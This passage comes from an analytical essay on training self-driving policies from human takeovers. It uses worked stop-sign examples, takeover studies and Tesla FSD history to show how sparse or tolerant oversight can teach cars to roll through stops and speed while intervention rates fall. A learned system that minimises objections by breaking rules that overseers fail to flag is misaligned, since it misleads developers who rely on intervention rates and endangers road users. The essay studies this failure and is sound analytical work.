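The prior helps only if it contains information that the interventions lack. Pronovost and colleagues obtained their priors by imitating a highly trained policy, with varying success, so staying close to the prior in these experiments meant staying close to a policy that could roughly land. When they built a prior from the intervention signal alone, it succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

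A driving policy usually gets its prior from human driving, which contains both skill and bad habits, and RIFT cannot separate them. If people roll through stop signs in the demonstrations and the overseer tolerates it, the car learns to do the same through the tie-breaker that teaches the lander to land. This follows from Pronovost and colleagues' result, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves.

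One experiment with RIFT comes close to testing an overseer who tolerates violations. Some simulated overseers reacted only to how the lander was doing horizontally. RIFT mostly landed the craft under these overseers too, and its failures were crashes into the ground, which they never objected to.

Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the prior stops fully at 10% of stop signs, rolls through 85% and drives straight through 5%. The table gives the probability of an intervention for each action, and the policy that results when ω is close to zero.

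| Overseer | φ for full stop | φ for rolling | φ for driving through | Result with the prior as tie-breaker | Result with entropy as tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Always stops | Always stops |
| Tolerant | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Rolls 89.5%, stops 10.5% | Rolls 50%, stops 50% |
| Violation-preferring | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | Always rolls | Always rolls |

For a single choice like this one, the new policy has a simple formula:

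π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω).

The symbol ∝ means that the three results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general version, in which training tilts the original probabilities exponentially toward higher reward. With the tolerant overseer, the tilt removes driving through and affects the other two actions equally, so rolling remains 8.5 times as likely as stopping, whatever the value of ω. The new probability of rolling is 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%.

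Under the tolerant overseer, the chance of an intervention at a stop sign falls from 4.5% to zero, while the share of illegal crossings barely changes, from 90% to 89.5%. Eliminating the outright run-throughs improves safety, because rolling through slowly is much less dangerous. But the intervention rate, the usual measure of progress, doesn't reflect the illegal crossings that remain.

When the overseer prefers violations, the intervention rate falls from 7.7% to 2%, and illegal crossings rise from 90% to 100%. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT always reduces interventions compared with the prior, unless the prior already leads to as few as possible. The guarantee holds here, and the system meets it by breaking the rule more often.

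Using entropy as a tie-breaker makes the car more lawful in this example only because the prior was so bad. The car still has only a 50% chance of stopping fully at each stop sign, which is also a poor policy. If the prior had stopped fully 90% of the time, RIFT would mostly preserve that habit, while entropy would reduce the rate to 50%.

The strict overseer's result also depends on a small ω. At ω = 0.5, the car would still roll 57% of the time, although the overseer objects to 90% of rolling stops. Rolling stays more common than stopping until ω drops below about 0.42. A developer who keeps the new policy close to the prior, for example to preserve its driving skill, also keeps the habits a strict overseer is trying to remove.

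It is unclear whether a real neural network would reproduce the 89.5%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the same kind of tie in language models whose training rewards every correct answer equally. As the penalty for departing from the original model approaches zero, the ideal result preserves the correct answers' relative probabilities. If the original model gave three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones 25% each, the correct ones end up at 20%, 44% and 36%.

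Dymetman warns that a network may be unable to represent this ideal exactly. Lowering the penalty then tends to concentrate the policy on a few correct answers. In the example, one policy is right 98% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time. Another is right 93% of the time and has nearly the ideal proportions. Training with a small enough penalty favors the first. A driving policy that has to cover thousands of junctions could collapse in a similar way, to always rolling or always stopping. Always rolling seems more likely, because rolling is much more common at the start.

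Even without a collapse, the way a policy is run can make rolling more frequent. Pronovost and colleagues ran their trained policies without randomness, so each took a single preferred action in each situation. A car with an 89.5% chance of rolling would roll every time if it always took its most probable action.

### A fleet with different kinds of overseers

Developers usually pool the data from many drivers into one policy. If every type of driver meets the car's stops and rolls equally often, the pooled φ is the average over drivers. The table shows two possible fleets with the same intervention probabilities as before.

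| Fleet | φ for full stop | φ for rolling | Result when ω is close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% tolerant, 20% violation-preferring, 10% strict | 0.060 | 0.094 | Always stops |
| 70% tolerant, 25% violation-preferring, 5% strict | 0.075 | 0.050 | Always rolls |

When 5% of the drivers switched from strict to lenient, every car in the fleet went from stopping at stop signs to rolling through them. This includes the cars of the remaining strict drivers, who now object at 90% of stop signs.

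The tolerant majority has no influence because it contributes zero to both columns. Each violation-preferring driver objects to full stops 30% of the time and to rolling stops 2% of the time, for a net effect of 0.28 toward rolling. Each strict driver has a net effect of 0.9 toward stopping. The fleet therefore learns to roll once there are more than about 3.2 violation-preferring drivers for every strict one. Each strict driver has more influence only because strict drivers object much more reliably in this example. If they took over at just 28% of rolling stops, perhaps because they were often too late, the tipping point would be one to one.

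Sampling error would hide the difference between 0.060 and 0.094 only briefly. In the first fleet, with the car following the prior, the difference reaches twice its standard error after roughly 2,300 stop signs, and even a small fleet could pass that many in a day.

Tolerant drivers matter once the prior has noticeable weight. At ω = 0.02, the first fleet rolls through 61% of stop signs, although a full stop draws fewer interventions. If all the tolerant drivers left and the others kept their two-to-one ratio, the car would roll through only 3%. Tolerant drivers are the majority and don't intervene, so they shrink the difference in intervention rates between rolling and stopping. A smaller difference is less likely to outweigh the prior, which favours rolling by 8.5 to 1. Tolerance never changes which behaviour draws fewer interventions, but it can make the difference too small to change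 what the car does.

### When the correction itself breaks the rule

The system described so far learns only from whether people intervene. Many methods also copy what people do next, so the system can learn violations from that too. Some of the 103 Tesla users in Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, said they switched the automation off to exceed the speed limit. A method that imitates takeovers would treat their speeding as correct driving.

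Suppose a car brakes for a stop sign, and a driver who prefers violations presses the accelerator before it stops. Human-gated DAgger stores the acceleration as an action to copy. Under the production method of Ren and colleagues, if the vehicle logs this as a takeover, the lawful braking just before it becomes a negative example. The software also makes a copy of the driver's manoeuvre shifted to start earlier, and discards it if the starting speed is off by more than 5 m/s or the heading by more than 30 degrees. Rolling through a stop sign would often pass both tests. None of these steps checks for the sign, though it is uncertain whether the scorer would then choose such a path.

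When several robots share a policy, one operator's habits can spread to all of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, includes a version of human-gated DAgger that updates one shared policy with takeovers from several robots. It uses only short sequences in which a human supplied every action, skips the first few starting points after each takeover, and draws on successful runs. These filters should remove fumbled handovers and failed attempts, but they would keep an operator's cleanly executed shortcut through an area that the site's rules close to robots.

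Tolerant overseers are no longer neutral here, because they correct a dangerous violation by demonstrating a milder one. This example uses the first fleet again, with a car that follows the prior. It assumes that strict drivers correct the car to a full stop and all other drivers correct it to the rolling stop they would make themselves. In 1,000 crossings there would be about 128 takeovers, and 47 of them would demonstrate a rolling stop. About 32 of those 47 would come from tolerant drivers taking over when the car was about to drive straight through.

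The mix of corrections also changes as the car improves. Once the car always stops, strict drivers have nothing to correct. Only drivers who prefer violations still take over, about 60 times per 1,000 crossings, and they always demonstrate a rolling stop. If the developer keeps adding corrections and the policy reproduces their proportions, the car eventually settles at making full stops about 54% of the time. The same fleet would stop every time if it learned only to avoid interventions.

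If training instead minimises the squared difference from the human's action, as is common, the policy tends toward the average action. Suppose the car's speed at the line is 0 mph for a full stop and 5 mph for a rolling stop. With 47 rolling stops among 128 corrections, the average is about 1.8 mph, which is slower than a typical rolling stop but still illegal.

Preference methods can make the effect stronger, because they also lower the probability of what the car was doing before the takeover. *TakeAD* (2025) alternates between imitating an expert's takeovers and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy to favour the expert's behaviour over its own. According to Ren and colleagues, the expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated world, so there was little reason to worry about deliberate speeding. If the expert were instead a driver who preferred violations,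 each comparison would rank rolling above stopping.

There are good reasons to trust human corrections less, though these reasons have little to do with rules. Ren and colleagues also tried a scorer that treated the recorded takeover path as the better option in each comparison. The resulting car succeeded in 76.31% of test scenes, about five percentage points fewer than with their own method. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined about 40,000 steps of human correction on simulated robots. In the same situations, the final policy's actions were worth at least as much as the human's and often differed from them. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest using corrections as hints about what to try, and using the task reward to decide what to keep.

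That would help with clumsy corrections, but a rolling stop is not clumsy, and a task reward that leaves out the law may still favour it. Ren and colleagues judged their scorer partly by how close its chosen path came to the human driver's in 15,202 frames of expert driving. The average distance was 1.56 metres, compared with 3.76 metres for a selector based on fixed rules. This is a sensible test of driving skill, but it would penalise a scorer for choosing a full stop wherever the human rolled through a stop sign.

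### What the stop-sign example leaves out

The example treats each stop sign as a single choice with no consequences, and the result for the tolerant overseer depends heavily on that. Suppose one rolling stop in a hundred leads, a few seconds later, to a close call that makes even a tolerant driver take over. Rolling then has an expected penalty of about 0.01, and stopping has none. The car would still roll 76% of the time at ω = 0.01, but almost never at ω = 0.001. A small later penalty can therefore discourage rolling even when the overseer doesn't object to it, provided the system can trace the takeover back to the rolling stop and ω is small enough.

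Small effects can also favor violations. If one full stop in a hundred makes the driver behind honk, and the tolerant driver responds by pressing the accelerator, the car learns to roll through stop signs everywhere. An exact tie between stopping and rolling may be rare in practice, and the tiebreaker could easily have nothing to do with the law or safety.

The overseers in the example also never change. Real drivers may get used to either rolling stops or full stops and no longer object to them. They may also stop using the system. One driver whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed reported using it less after full stops replaced rolling ones. If many such drivers switch the system off, their objections disappear from the data and the remaining fleet looks stricter. Losing strict drivers who object to rolling stops would make it look more lenient.

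The polytope argument holds for any fixed φ, but nobody has yet tested with human overseers what it implies about rule-breaking. Pronovost and colleagues used only simulated overseers, because it is hard to control exactly when a human steps in. The intervention probabilities in the stop-sign tables are invented, and the outcome for a real fleet depends on how often drivers object to lawful and unlawful behaviour.

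## When do people take over, and which violations do they leave unflagged?

Records of real takeovers can replace some of the invented numbers in the stop-sign example. Before an overseer flags a violation by intervening, they have to notice it, mind it enough to step in, and step in soon enough. The chance of a flag is therefore

P(flag) = P(notices) × P(objects, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having objected).

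Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so the product is exact even if the three depend on each other. Acting in time includes stepping in just before the violation to prevent it.

Suppose a driver notices 80% of rolling stops, minds 5% of those, and brakes in time for 60% of the ones they mind. The driver then flags 2.4% of all rolling stops. If a camera kept the driver's eyes on the road so that they noticed every rolling stop, they would still flag only 3%. If they instead minded half of the rolling stops they noticed, they would flag 24%.

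A takeover log gives at best the product. A driver who minds every rolling stop but notices only 4% of them could also produce the same 2.4%. To tell these two drivers apart, a developer needs other data, such as the drivers' own reasons or a record of where they were looking.

### People step in when progress stalls

Many simulated overseers, like those in the RLIF tests, react to a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether people do the same. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm through 24 training runs, which yielded about 200,000 recorded steps. A separately trained reference policy gave each situation a value, which is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal.

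The robot's individual actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but the recent trend differed. Before a takeover, the value had usually levelled off or dropped, and this held for all eight participants.

The researchers turned this into a model of when people intervene. If the value has risen by less than a threshold δ over the last k steps, the simulated overseer intervenes with probability α, and otherwise with a lower probability β. Suppose the value is 0.99^n, where n is the number of steps left to the goal. A robot 50 steps away has a value of 0.605, and after ten good steps its value is 0.669, an increase of 0.064. If it spends those ten steps fumbling with an object, the increase is zero. With a threshold of 0.03, the overseer would intervene with probability α only when the robot fumbles.

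On held-out data, the model predicted 61% of the real interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real, compared with 11.4% for the bad-action model and 8.4% for random guesses made at the rate people intervened. It therefore predicted about three and a half times as many interventions as people made. Stalled progress seems to matter, but it doesn't explain most of the timing.

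In a second test, four people supervised six training methods on two tasks. The methods' ranking by final success was the same under the progress model as under human supervision. This makes the model useful for choosing a training method without recruiting people. The match is weaker evidence about people, because very different overseers could produce the same ranking of six methods, and two of the six learned almost nothing under human supervision.

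The instructions may also have shaped the finding. According to the study, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. People given different instructions might have intervened for other reasons.

The tasks had no rules to break, so any conclusion about violations is an inference. Suppose a warehouse robot has to wait at a marked crossing until a light changes, but would make good progress if it ignored the light. An overseer who judged only by progress would take over when the robot waited and leave it alone when it ignored the light. People who know why a robot is waiting may be more patient, but drivers do get impatient with making a full stop at an empty junction, which also has no visible benefit.

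### Commuters who wanted to go faster

The clearest evidence on why drivers take over comes from *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), because drivers gave their reasons on the spot. Seventeen Porsche employees borrowed test cars for a week of commuting. The cars had a production function that controls speed but not steering. It keeps to the posted limit, slows for bends and roundabouts, and follows the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, the driver tapped a phone on the windscreen and said why. The study collected 3,335 annotated interventions over 165 drives and 4,334 km, an average of one every 1.7 minutes.

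If each driver counts equally, 53.7% of the interventions adjusted the car's behaviour to the driver's taste in situations the function could handle. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic situations the function isn't built for, such as red lights and giving way, and 12.3% corrected for faulty map or sensor information. The most common single reason, at 25.6%, was the speed on straight roads. In about 85% of those cases, the driver wanted to exceed the limit and usually raised the set speed with a lever, but sometimes pressed the accelerator.

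These shares partly reflect the large amount of straight road in commutes. In a doctoral thesis on the same drives, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, Schwager (2026) corrected for this by dividing the number of interventions by the number of occasions on which the driver could have intervened. The thesis uses slightly revised counts.

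| Situation | Occasions | Driver chose a higher speed | Driver chose a lower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 2,463 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| Change to a higher limit | 1,028 | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Change to a lower limit | 956 | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| Roundabout | 362 | 66.3% | 1.4% |
| Curve | 807 | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Turn | 528 | 17.8% | 12.3% |

The first row is close to a measured φ for lawful behaviour. Drivers intervened on 34.2% of straight stretches because a car keeping to the limit was too slow for them. That rate is for all 17 drivers together, whereas in the stop-sign example only the violation-preferring minority objected to lawful behaviour about that often (30% of the time). However, many people take going slightly over the limit less seriously than rolling through a stop sign.

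The second row also involves rule-breaking. The function speeds up only after passing the sign for the higher limit, so a driver who accelerates earlier exceeds the limit still in force. In roundabouts and bends, the function often drives well below the limit, so a driver can go faster there without breaking any rule.

A developer who logs only pedal use would miss most of the drivers' attempts to go faster. Drivers in the thesis adjusted their speed on straight roads 968 times, and in 703 of those cases they raised the set speed. A log of disengagements would miss these increases too, because the automation stays on when a driver changes the set speed.

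The drivers differed considerably. Two of the 17 never set a speed above the limit. Only two intervened in the same direction on at least 80% of straight stretches, so even drivers who often wanted more speed accepted the limit much of the time. Schwager found that drivers were more consistent at a particular place than across all places of the same type. For example, a driver might speed up on the same stretch every morning but not intervene on a similar one a few kilometres later.

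All 17 participants worked in or around driver assistance at a sports car maker, so they may like speed more than the average driver. They drove mostly on rural roads in south-western Germany. The researchers excluded nine of the original 26 participants, four because of technical faults and five for poor annotations or not following the instructions. A sample like this can show that people often intervene against lawful driving, but not how common this is across a fleet.

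The function is designed to keep to the speed limit, so the commutes provide little evidence of how drivers would react to a car that speeds on its own. A later simulator test in the thesis provides some. In the test, 43 Porsche employees drove a 4.5 km rural route, first with the standard function and then with a version that had learned from their own interventions. The learning version adopted the set speeds they had chosen, including speeds above the limit. Where they had used the pedals, it moved its speed about halfway toward theirs.

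The share of driving time with an active intervention fell from 55% with the standard version to 23% with the learning version, and 40 of the 43 participants rated the learned speeds higher. Eleven criticised the standard version for sticking rigidly to the limit. So drivers seem to object much less to speeding at speeds they chose earlier. But the figures don't separate speeding from lawful changes, such as taking bends faster or slower, and everyone tried the learning version second. The simulated road also had no other traffic, which makes speeding feel safer than it is.

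### Violations that drivers do object to

In some cases in the commuter data, the function had the wrong speed limit, so the car either drove too slowly or broke the legal limit on its own. In Schwager's counts, drivers corrected the speed upward 150 times, by accelerating or raising the set speed, and downward 23 times.

This doesn't prove that drivers overlooked the car's speeding, because nobody counted how often the limit was wrong in each direction. The function may have had too low a limit more often than too high a one. But if the two errors were equally common, there were at least 150 of each, and the drivers flagged no more than about 15% of the errors that made the car too fast. To get the real rate, someone would have to count the errors independently of the drivers' reactions.

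Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews with Tesla users show more clearly which violations people won't accept. Most of the users had both Autopilot, which is mainly for highways, and FSD Beta, a test version of Tesla's system for other roads. One driver took over when the car didn't slow down as it followed another vehicle toward a light that had turned red. Another hit the brake because the car was about to drive straight through a stop sign. A third driver has to stop the car from moving into the bus lane on every commute. These drivers clearly objected to rule-breaking, so we can't assume that drivers tolerate all of it.

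The study also lists rolling through stop signs among the reasons for disengaging, but the three drivers quoted under that heading object to lawful or overcautious behaviour. Two dislike the full stops that the car has made since the US road safety regulator stepped in, and one of these says they make the drive "less natural". The third takes over because the car hesitates too long at busy intersections. A developer who saw only a log of takeovers at stop signs could easily conclude that these drivers wanted the car to be more cautious.

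Drivers also take over so they can speed. One interviewee turns FSD Beta off when running late, because it obeys the law. Another turns the automation off before speeding past other cars and then turns it back on, because the car locks drivers out of it if they go too fast while using it. Both records would contain a disengagement, but the drivers objected to the system following the rules.

Custom seems to explain these reactions better than the law does. Running a red light is dangerous, and other drivers rarely do it. Rolling stops and moderate speeding are so common that a car that avoids them stands out. Several interviewees also said they press the accelerator at intersections or roundabouts because they worry about annoying the drivers behind them. This worry mostly discourages hesitation and full stops, so it probably makes people less likely to flag quick violations and more likely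 to take over when the car drives slowly and lawfully.

Drivers sometimes let a serious violation happen on purpose. One interviewee tested how the car would handle a stop sign at 45 mph, and it went past the sign before stopping. The driver held back out of curiosity, which is probably more common among people who volunteer to try unfinished software than among ordinary owners.

The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Nordhoff and De Winter report each reason that at least five people mentioned, without saying how many did. They recruited through online Tesla communities, 91% of the participants were men, and 30% were engineers. Participants also described events from memory, and the researchers had no vehicle logs to check their accounts against.

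### Takeovers without a stated reason

Most developers can judge a takeover only from the vehicle's signals. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) shows that these signals can mislead. The study covered 739 takeovers by 16 men, eight driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight driving Teslas with Autopilot. Software grouped the takeovers by the car's speed, braking, acceleration and steering, measured mostly in the ten seconds after the driver took control.

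One group consisted of accelerating takeovers, 12 in the Cadillacs and 42 in the Teslas. The cars were doing about 25 mph at the time and were close behind other vehicles. In the ten seconds before the takeover, their lowest speed was on average 36 mph below the limit in the Cadillacs and 29 mph below it in the Teslas. The drivers were therefore probably trying to get moving again in slow traffic, not to break the speed limit.

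The speeding was in a different group, the most common Autopilot takeovers (324 of the 525), which involved little change in speed or direction. In the ten seconds before these takeovers, the car's lowest speed averaged 5.9 mph above the limit. The drivers had probably set that speed themselves, and many seem to have been content with it until they took over for some other reason. In about 40% of these cases, the car left the highway within a minute.

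A method that penalises the seconds before a takeover would penalise some of this speeding by accident, whether or not the driver minded it, just as it would penalise the rolling stop shortly before a missed turn.

The 5.9 mph figure is an average, so some of the cars were within the limit. The speed limits came from OpenStreetMap, a public map edited by volunteers, which can be out of date. The Tesla recordings date from 2016 to 2018, so they are better evidence of how people used a speed setting than of how current systems drive.

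People's stated reasons for intervening can make later logs easier to interpret. Schwager trained a classifier on the commuters' annotations to recognise from vehicle signals alone which interventions expressed a preference about speed at a particular place. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 92.1%. Many of its errors involved drivers giving way to others, because the signals contained little information about surrounding traffic. A developer could use such a classifier to discard takeovers that had nothing to do with the car's speed, but not to interpret the times when drivers didn't intervene, because the commuters only gave reasons when they did.

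### Attention and trust

Drivers can only object to violations they notice, and attention tends to slip with use, as it did among Reagan and colleagues' volunteers and Anthropic's testers. But over eight drives, the Porsche commuters intervened less on the first than on later ones, and Schwager found no significant change after the first.

But the drivers had to correct the Porsche function every 1.7 minutes and record a reason each time. They never went weeks without seeing an error, which is when attention would be most likely to lapse.

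Trust in a system depends on how well it has worked. Many of the FSD Beta users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed watched the car closely because it kept making mistakes. Some took over before they knew whether it would make a mistake, because the mistake could be a crash. Several turned it off when they were tired, since supervising it took so much attention. Drivers were less careful with Autopilot, which was more predictable. One driver forgot to touch the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system shut itself off.

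If drivers pay less attention to a more reliable system, its improvement can look larger than it is. Suppose an update halves the number of rolling stops, and drivers who have come to trust the car notice 20% of the remaining ones, down from 80%. The number of flags then falls by almost 90%, although the number of violations falls by only half. The developer would see a large improvement in the log and have fewer examples to use in fixing the remaining violations.

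People can also notice a fault, dislike it and still do nothing. In the Porsche study, one driver with a long commute got tired of intervening and eventually accepted what the car did. Another felt that correcting the car was pointless, because it drove the same way the next time. A system that visibly learns could help the second driver but not the first. Both drivers have a lower chance of objecting in the formula, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from their inaction that they were content.

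Some violations are harder to catch than others. Speeding can last for minutes while the speed stays on the display, but a rolling stop is over within seconds. A driver can catch an illegal turn on red only if they have seen the sign that forbids it. Attention and reaction time should therefore affect takeovers most for brief violations and for rules that depend on a single sign. When a driver doesn't take over during a long stretch of speeding, that is more likely to reflect their preferences.

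### Drivers and roads missing from the record

An overseer can flag a violation only while the system is on, and people choose when to use it. The Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed described switching it off in heavy traffic, on unfamiliar roads, in bad weather and with family in the car. One driver let it continue on an empty freeway at two in the morning, but usually had to disengage it in traffic.

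The record therefore contains too many quiet, familiar roads, where a violation seems harmless. Suppose drivers flag 5% of rolling stops on empty streets and 60% in traffic. If 90% of the supervised stop signs are on empty streets, the overall flag rate is 10.5%. If people used the system equally in both settings, the rate would be 32.5%. A developer who trained a car on the first record and then released it to drive everywhere would underestimate how much people mind rolling stops in traffic.

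Hurried drivers are missing for a different reason. Several interviewees drive manually when they are short of time, which is presumably when they most want to speed. The log then contains no takeover if they never turn the system on, or a single disengagement if they turn it off at the start of the trip. Either way, it omits the many moments when they would have overruled a law-abiding car.

The system's abilities and the overseer's job also affect what gets recorded. Missed turns and lane changes caused most of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues logged, but the Porsche function doesn't steer, so it can't cause either. Professional test drivers may be told to wait before taking over. An intervention rate from one of these groups is a poor estimate of φ for another, even if both drive past the same stop signs.

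## Has driver feedback taught cars to break traffic law?

Tesla is the best-documented case for studying whether cars on the road have learned to break traffic law from the people who supervise them. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and handles junctions on ordinary roads while the owner watches. Recall papers, former employees' accounts and company filings describe FSD's development since 2020.

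A car can come to break traffic law in at least three ways. Engineers can build the violation in as a setting, a neural network can copy it from human drivers, or the network can keep or strengthen the copied habit because supervising drivers never object. Only the third would be learning from driver feedback. A car may also break the law by mistake, such as when it misreads a traffic light. A pedestrian who sees a Tesla roll through a stop sign can't tell which of these causes is responsible.

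### A rolling stop that engineers designed

In October 2020, Tesla gave early testers of FSD Beta a "rolling stop" function. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good, with no moving cars nearby and no pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a complete stop.

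The rolling stop was plainly a designed setting, because a network that had learned the behavior from people would hardly have dropped it whenever a side road had a limit of 35 mph. Tesla met the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. A software update then disabled the function. The recall covered all 53,822 cars with FSD Beta, but far fewer owners may have enabled rolling stops.

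No supervising driver seems to have objected formally during the 15 months before the recall decision. Tesla knew of no crashes, warranty claims or field reports related to the function, and the regulator raised the matter. The lack of complaints is weak evidence about drivers in general, because anyone who disliked rolling stops could leave the setting off. Engineers may have built the function because customers were impatient with full stops, but Tesla gave no reason.

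Removing the setting did not end the problem. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA had pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. The software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to come to a complete stop, and disobey speed limits. Incomplete stops in cars that had received the update must have had another cause, such as a fault in the code, a missed sign or a learned habit.

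### Copying people who don't stop

Better evidence about copying comes from a drive that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, streamed live in August 2023 to introduce version 12 of the software (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Musk said version 12 had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign, because the system learned from videos of Teslas on the road.

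At one junction, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

So Tesla's engineers expected that a network copying ordinary drivers would roll through stop signs. If Elluswamy's figure applied to the training data, 10,000 crossings would include only 50 full stops, and each would need 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for the two groups to have equal total weight. The figure probably depends on a strict definition of stopping, under which a driver creeping at 1 mph has not stopped.

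Even strict overseers would struggle to correct such a lopsided prior policy. In the earlier stop-sign example, their objections made full stops more common once ω, the weight on staying close to the prior, fell below about 0.42. With a prior that stops 0.5% of the time, ω would have to be below 0.17 for the same to happen.

Musk took over during the same drive when the car almost ran a red light. Kothari mentions no takeover at the stop sign, so a log of the trip would record a takeover for the red light and apparently none for the rolling stop, as one would expect with a tolerant overseer. But copying is enough to explain the rolling stop, and the car had the habit before that drive.

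Tesla also deliberately collects examples of careful driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports about two million miles in Europe that trained operators drove by hand to produce high-quality data. It describes FSD as a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and Tesla expects respect for traffic rules to emerge from this imitation. The training data therefore probably shows more lawful driving than a random sample of owners' driving would, but the mix is not public.

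### Signs that labellers had instructions to ignore

People who label video can also teach a network which rules matter. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* reports that Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers who labeled video for Autopilot in 2024. Seven said that Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of local traffic rules, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* (2024). Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them.

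If a labeller marks the red light at a junction but not the sign that forbids turning, the labels are the same as for a junction where turning on red is legal. The network may then learn to turn on red at both.

The workers' accounts suggest that the developer chose this behavior deliberately, much like the rolling-stop setting, except that owners couldn't turn it on or off. One former worker attributed it to a "driver-first mentality", which aimed to make the car drive like a human and not like a robot that just follows rules. Tesla may have been anticipating what drivers would tolerate, but the network could have learned the behavior without any takeovers. The accounts come from unnamed workers and don't establish how finished cars behaved at such signs.

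InsideEVs also cites an earlier Business Insider report that labellers were told to prioritize flaws that Musk encountered and flaws in videos that other owners posted online. Prioritizing these flaws gives a few overseers far more influence than the rest. If those overseers notice hesitation and like the car to drive briskly, engineers will get many complaints about slow, lawful driving and very few about rolling stops.

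### Test drivers who learned to wait

Some of Tesla's professional test drivers let violations happen as part of their job. Braga (2024), in *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, summarises Business Insider's interviews with three Autopilot engineers and nine current and former members of a test group called Project Rodeo. One team, called "critical intervention", let the software drive and took over only to prevent a collision. Its cars ran red lights, crossed double yellow lines, ignored stop signs and exceeded speed limits on public roads.

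When drivers took over because they felt uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had acted too soon. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said nobody told him outright to break the law, but it was strongly implied. He was trained to brake only once the wheels touched the white line. Another former tester came within three feet of a cyclist before braking, and the trainer called the late reaction "perfect".

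Waiting to step in let engineers see whether the car would correct itself, and a former Autopilot engineer said the team wanted to know what had led the car to its decision. A "golden manual" team, by contrast, drove without any assistance and followed the rules strictly.

These interviews are the best public evidence that people supervising Teslas knowingly and routinely let violations pass. The instructions reduced the intervention probability φ to nearly zero for any violation that was not about to cause a crash, whatever the driver thought of it.

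Whether the cars learned from drivers not intervening depends on what Tesla did with the recordings. If engineers reviewed them and marked each red light the car ran as a fault, waiting produced useful examples of what not to do. If the recordings had gone straight into a method such as Expert Intervention Learning, running a red light without a near miss could have counted as good enough. The engineers' comments suggest that people studied the recordings, so the first possibility seems more likely, at least for serious violations.

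Waiting also makes the blame-assignment problem worse. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 36 metres to stop gently, so if it fails to brake, the mistake comes almost three seconds before it reaches the line.

### Speeding as a product choice

Tesla has been more open about speeding. In October 2025, it added a speed profile called Mad Max to the milder Chill, Standard and Hurry. Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY" in its release notes, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The industry watcher Sawyer Merritt shared a video of a car in this mode doing 84 mph in a 65 mph zone. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and stressed that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla also tells drivers that they are responsible for the car's speed.

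Mad Max is a designed setting, but the developer can also learn from a driver's choice to select it. That choice is deliberate, so it is better evidence of what the driver wants than a failure to take over.

The setting could also distort what the network learns. People who select Mad Max will rarely take over to stop the car from speeding, so their drives will contain long stretches of uncorrected speeding. The network can learn to limit that behavior to Mad Max if training takes the selected profile into account, but otherwise it could learn to speed in Standard too. No public information shows whether Tesla's training accounts for the profile.

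In a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished in May 2026, five of the nine former Tesla labellers interviewed said that FSD clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low-priority problem. One described cars regularly going 20 to 30 mph over the limit after the launch of Mad Max. Another reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

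Labellers saw only the clips they received, and Tesla may have selected many of those because something had gone wrong, so "regularly" can't be read as a rate for the whole fleet. Reuters relied on the workers' descriptions and did not review the videos. It is also unclear how many of the drivers had asked for the speed.

The low priority given to fixing speeding is more informative than the speeds. Four former employees told Reuters that new projects often followed news reports or social media posts about a mistake. One project dealt with railway crossings, and another with sunlight after a reflection from a passenger's watch had blinded a camera. Engineers therefore worked on problems that people had complained about. Speeding that suits the driver produces fewer complaints, so it can persist even if no algorithm treats silence as approval. This is the strongest evidence in the Tesla record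 that missing objections have an effect, but the effect comes through managers' priorities. Managers also had a decent reason for those priorities, because other teams were working on the software's failure to recognise school buses.

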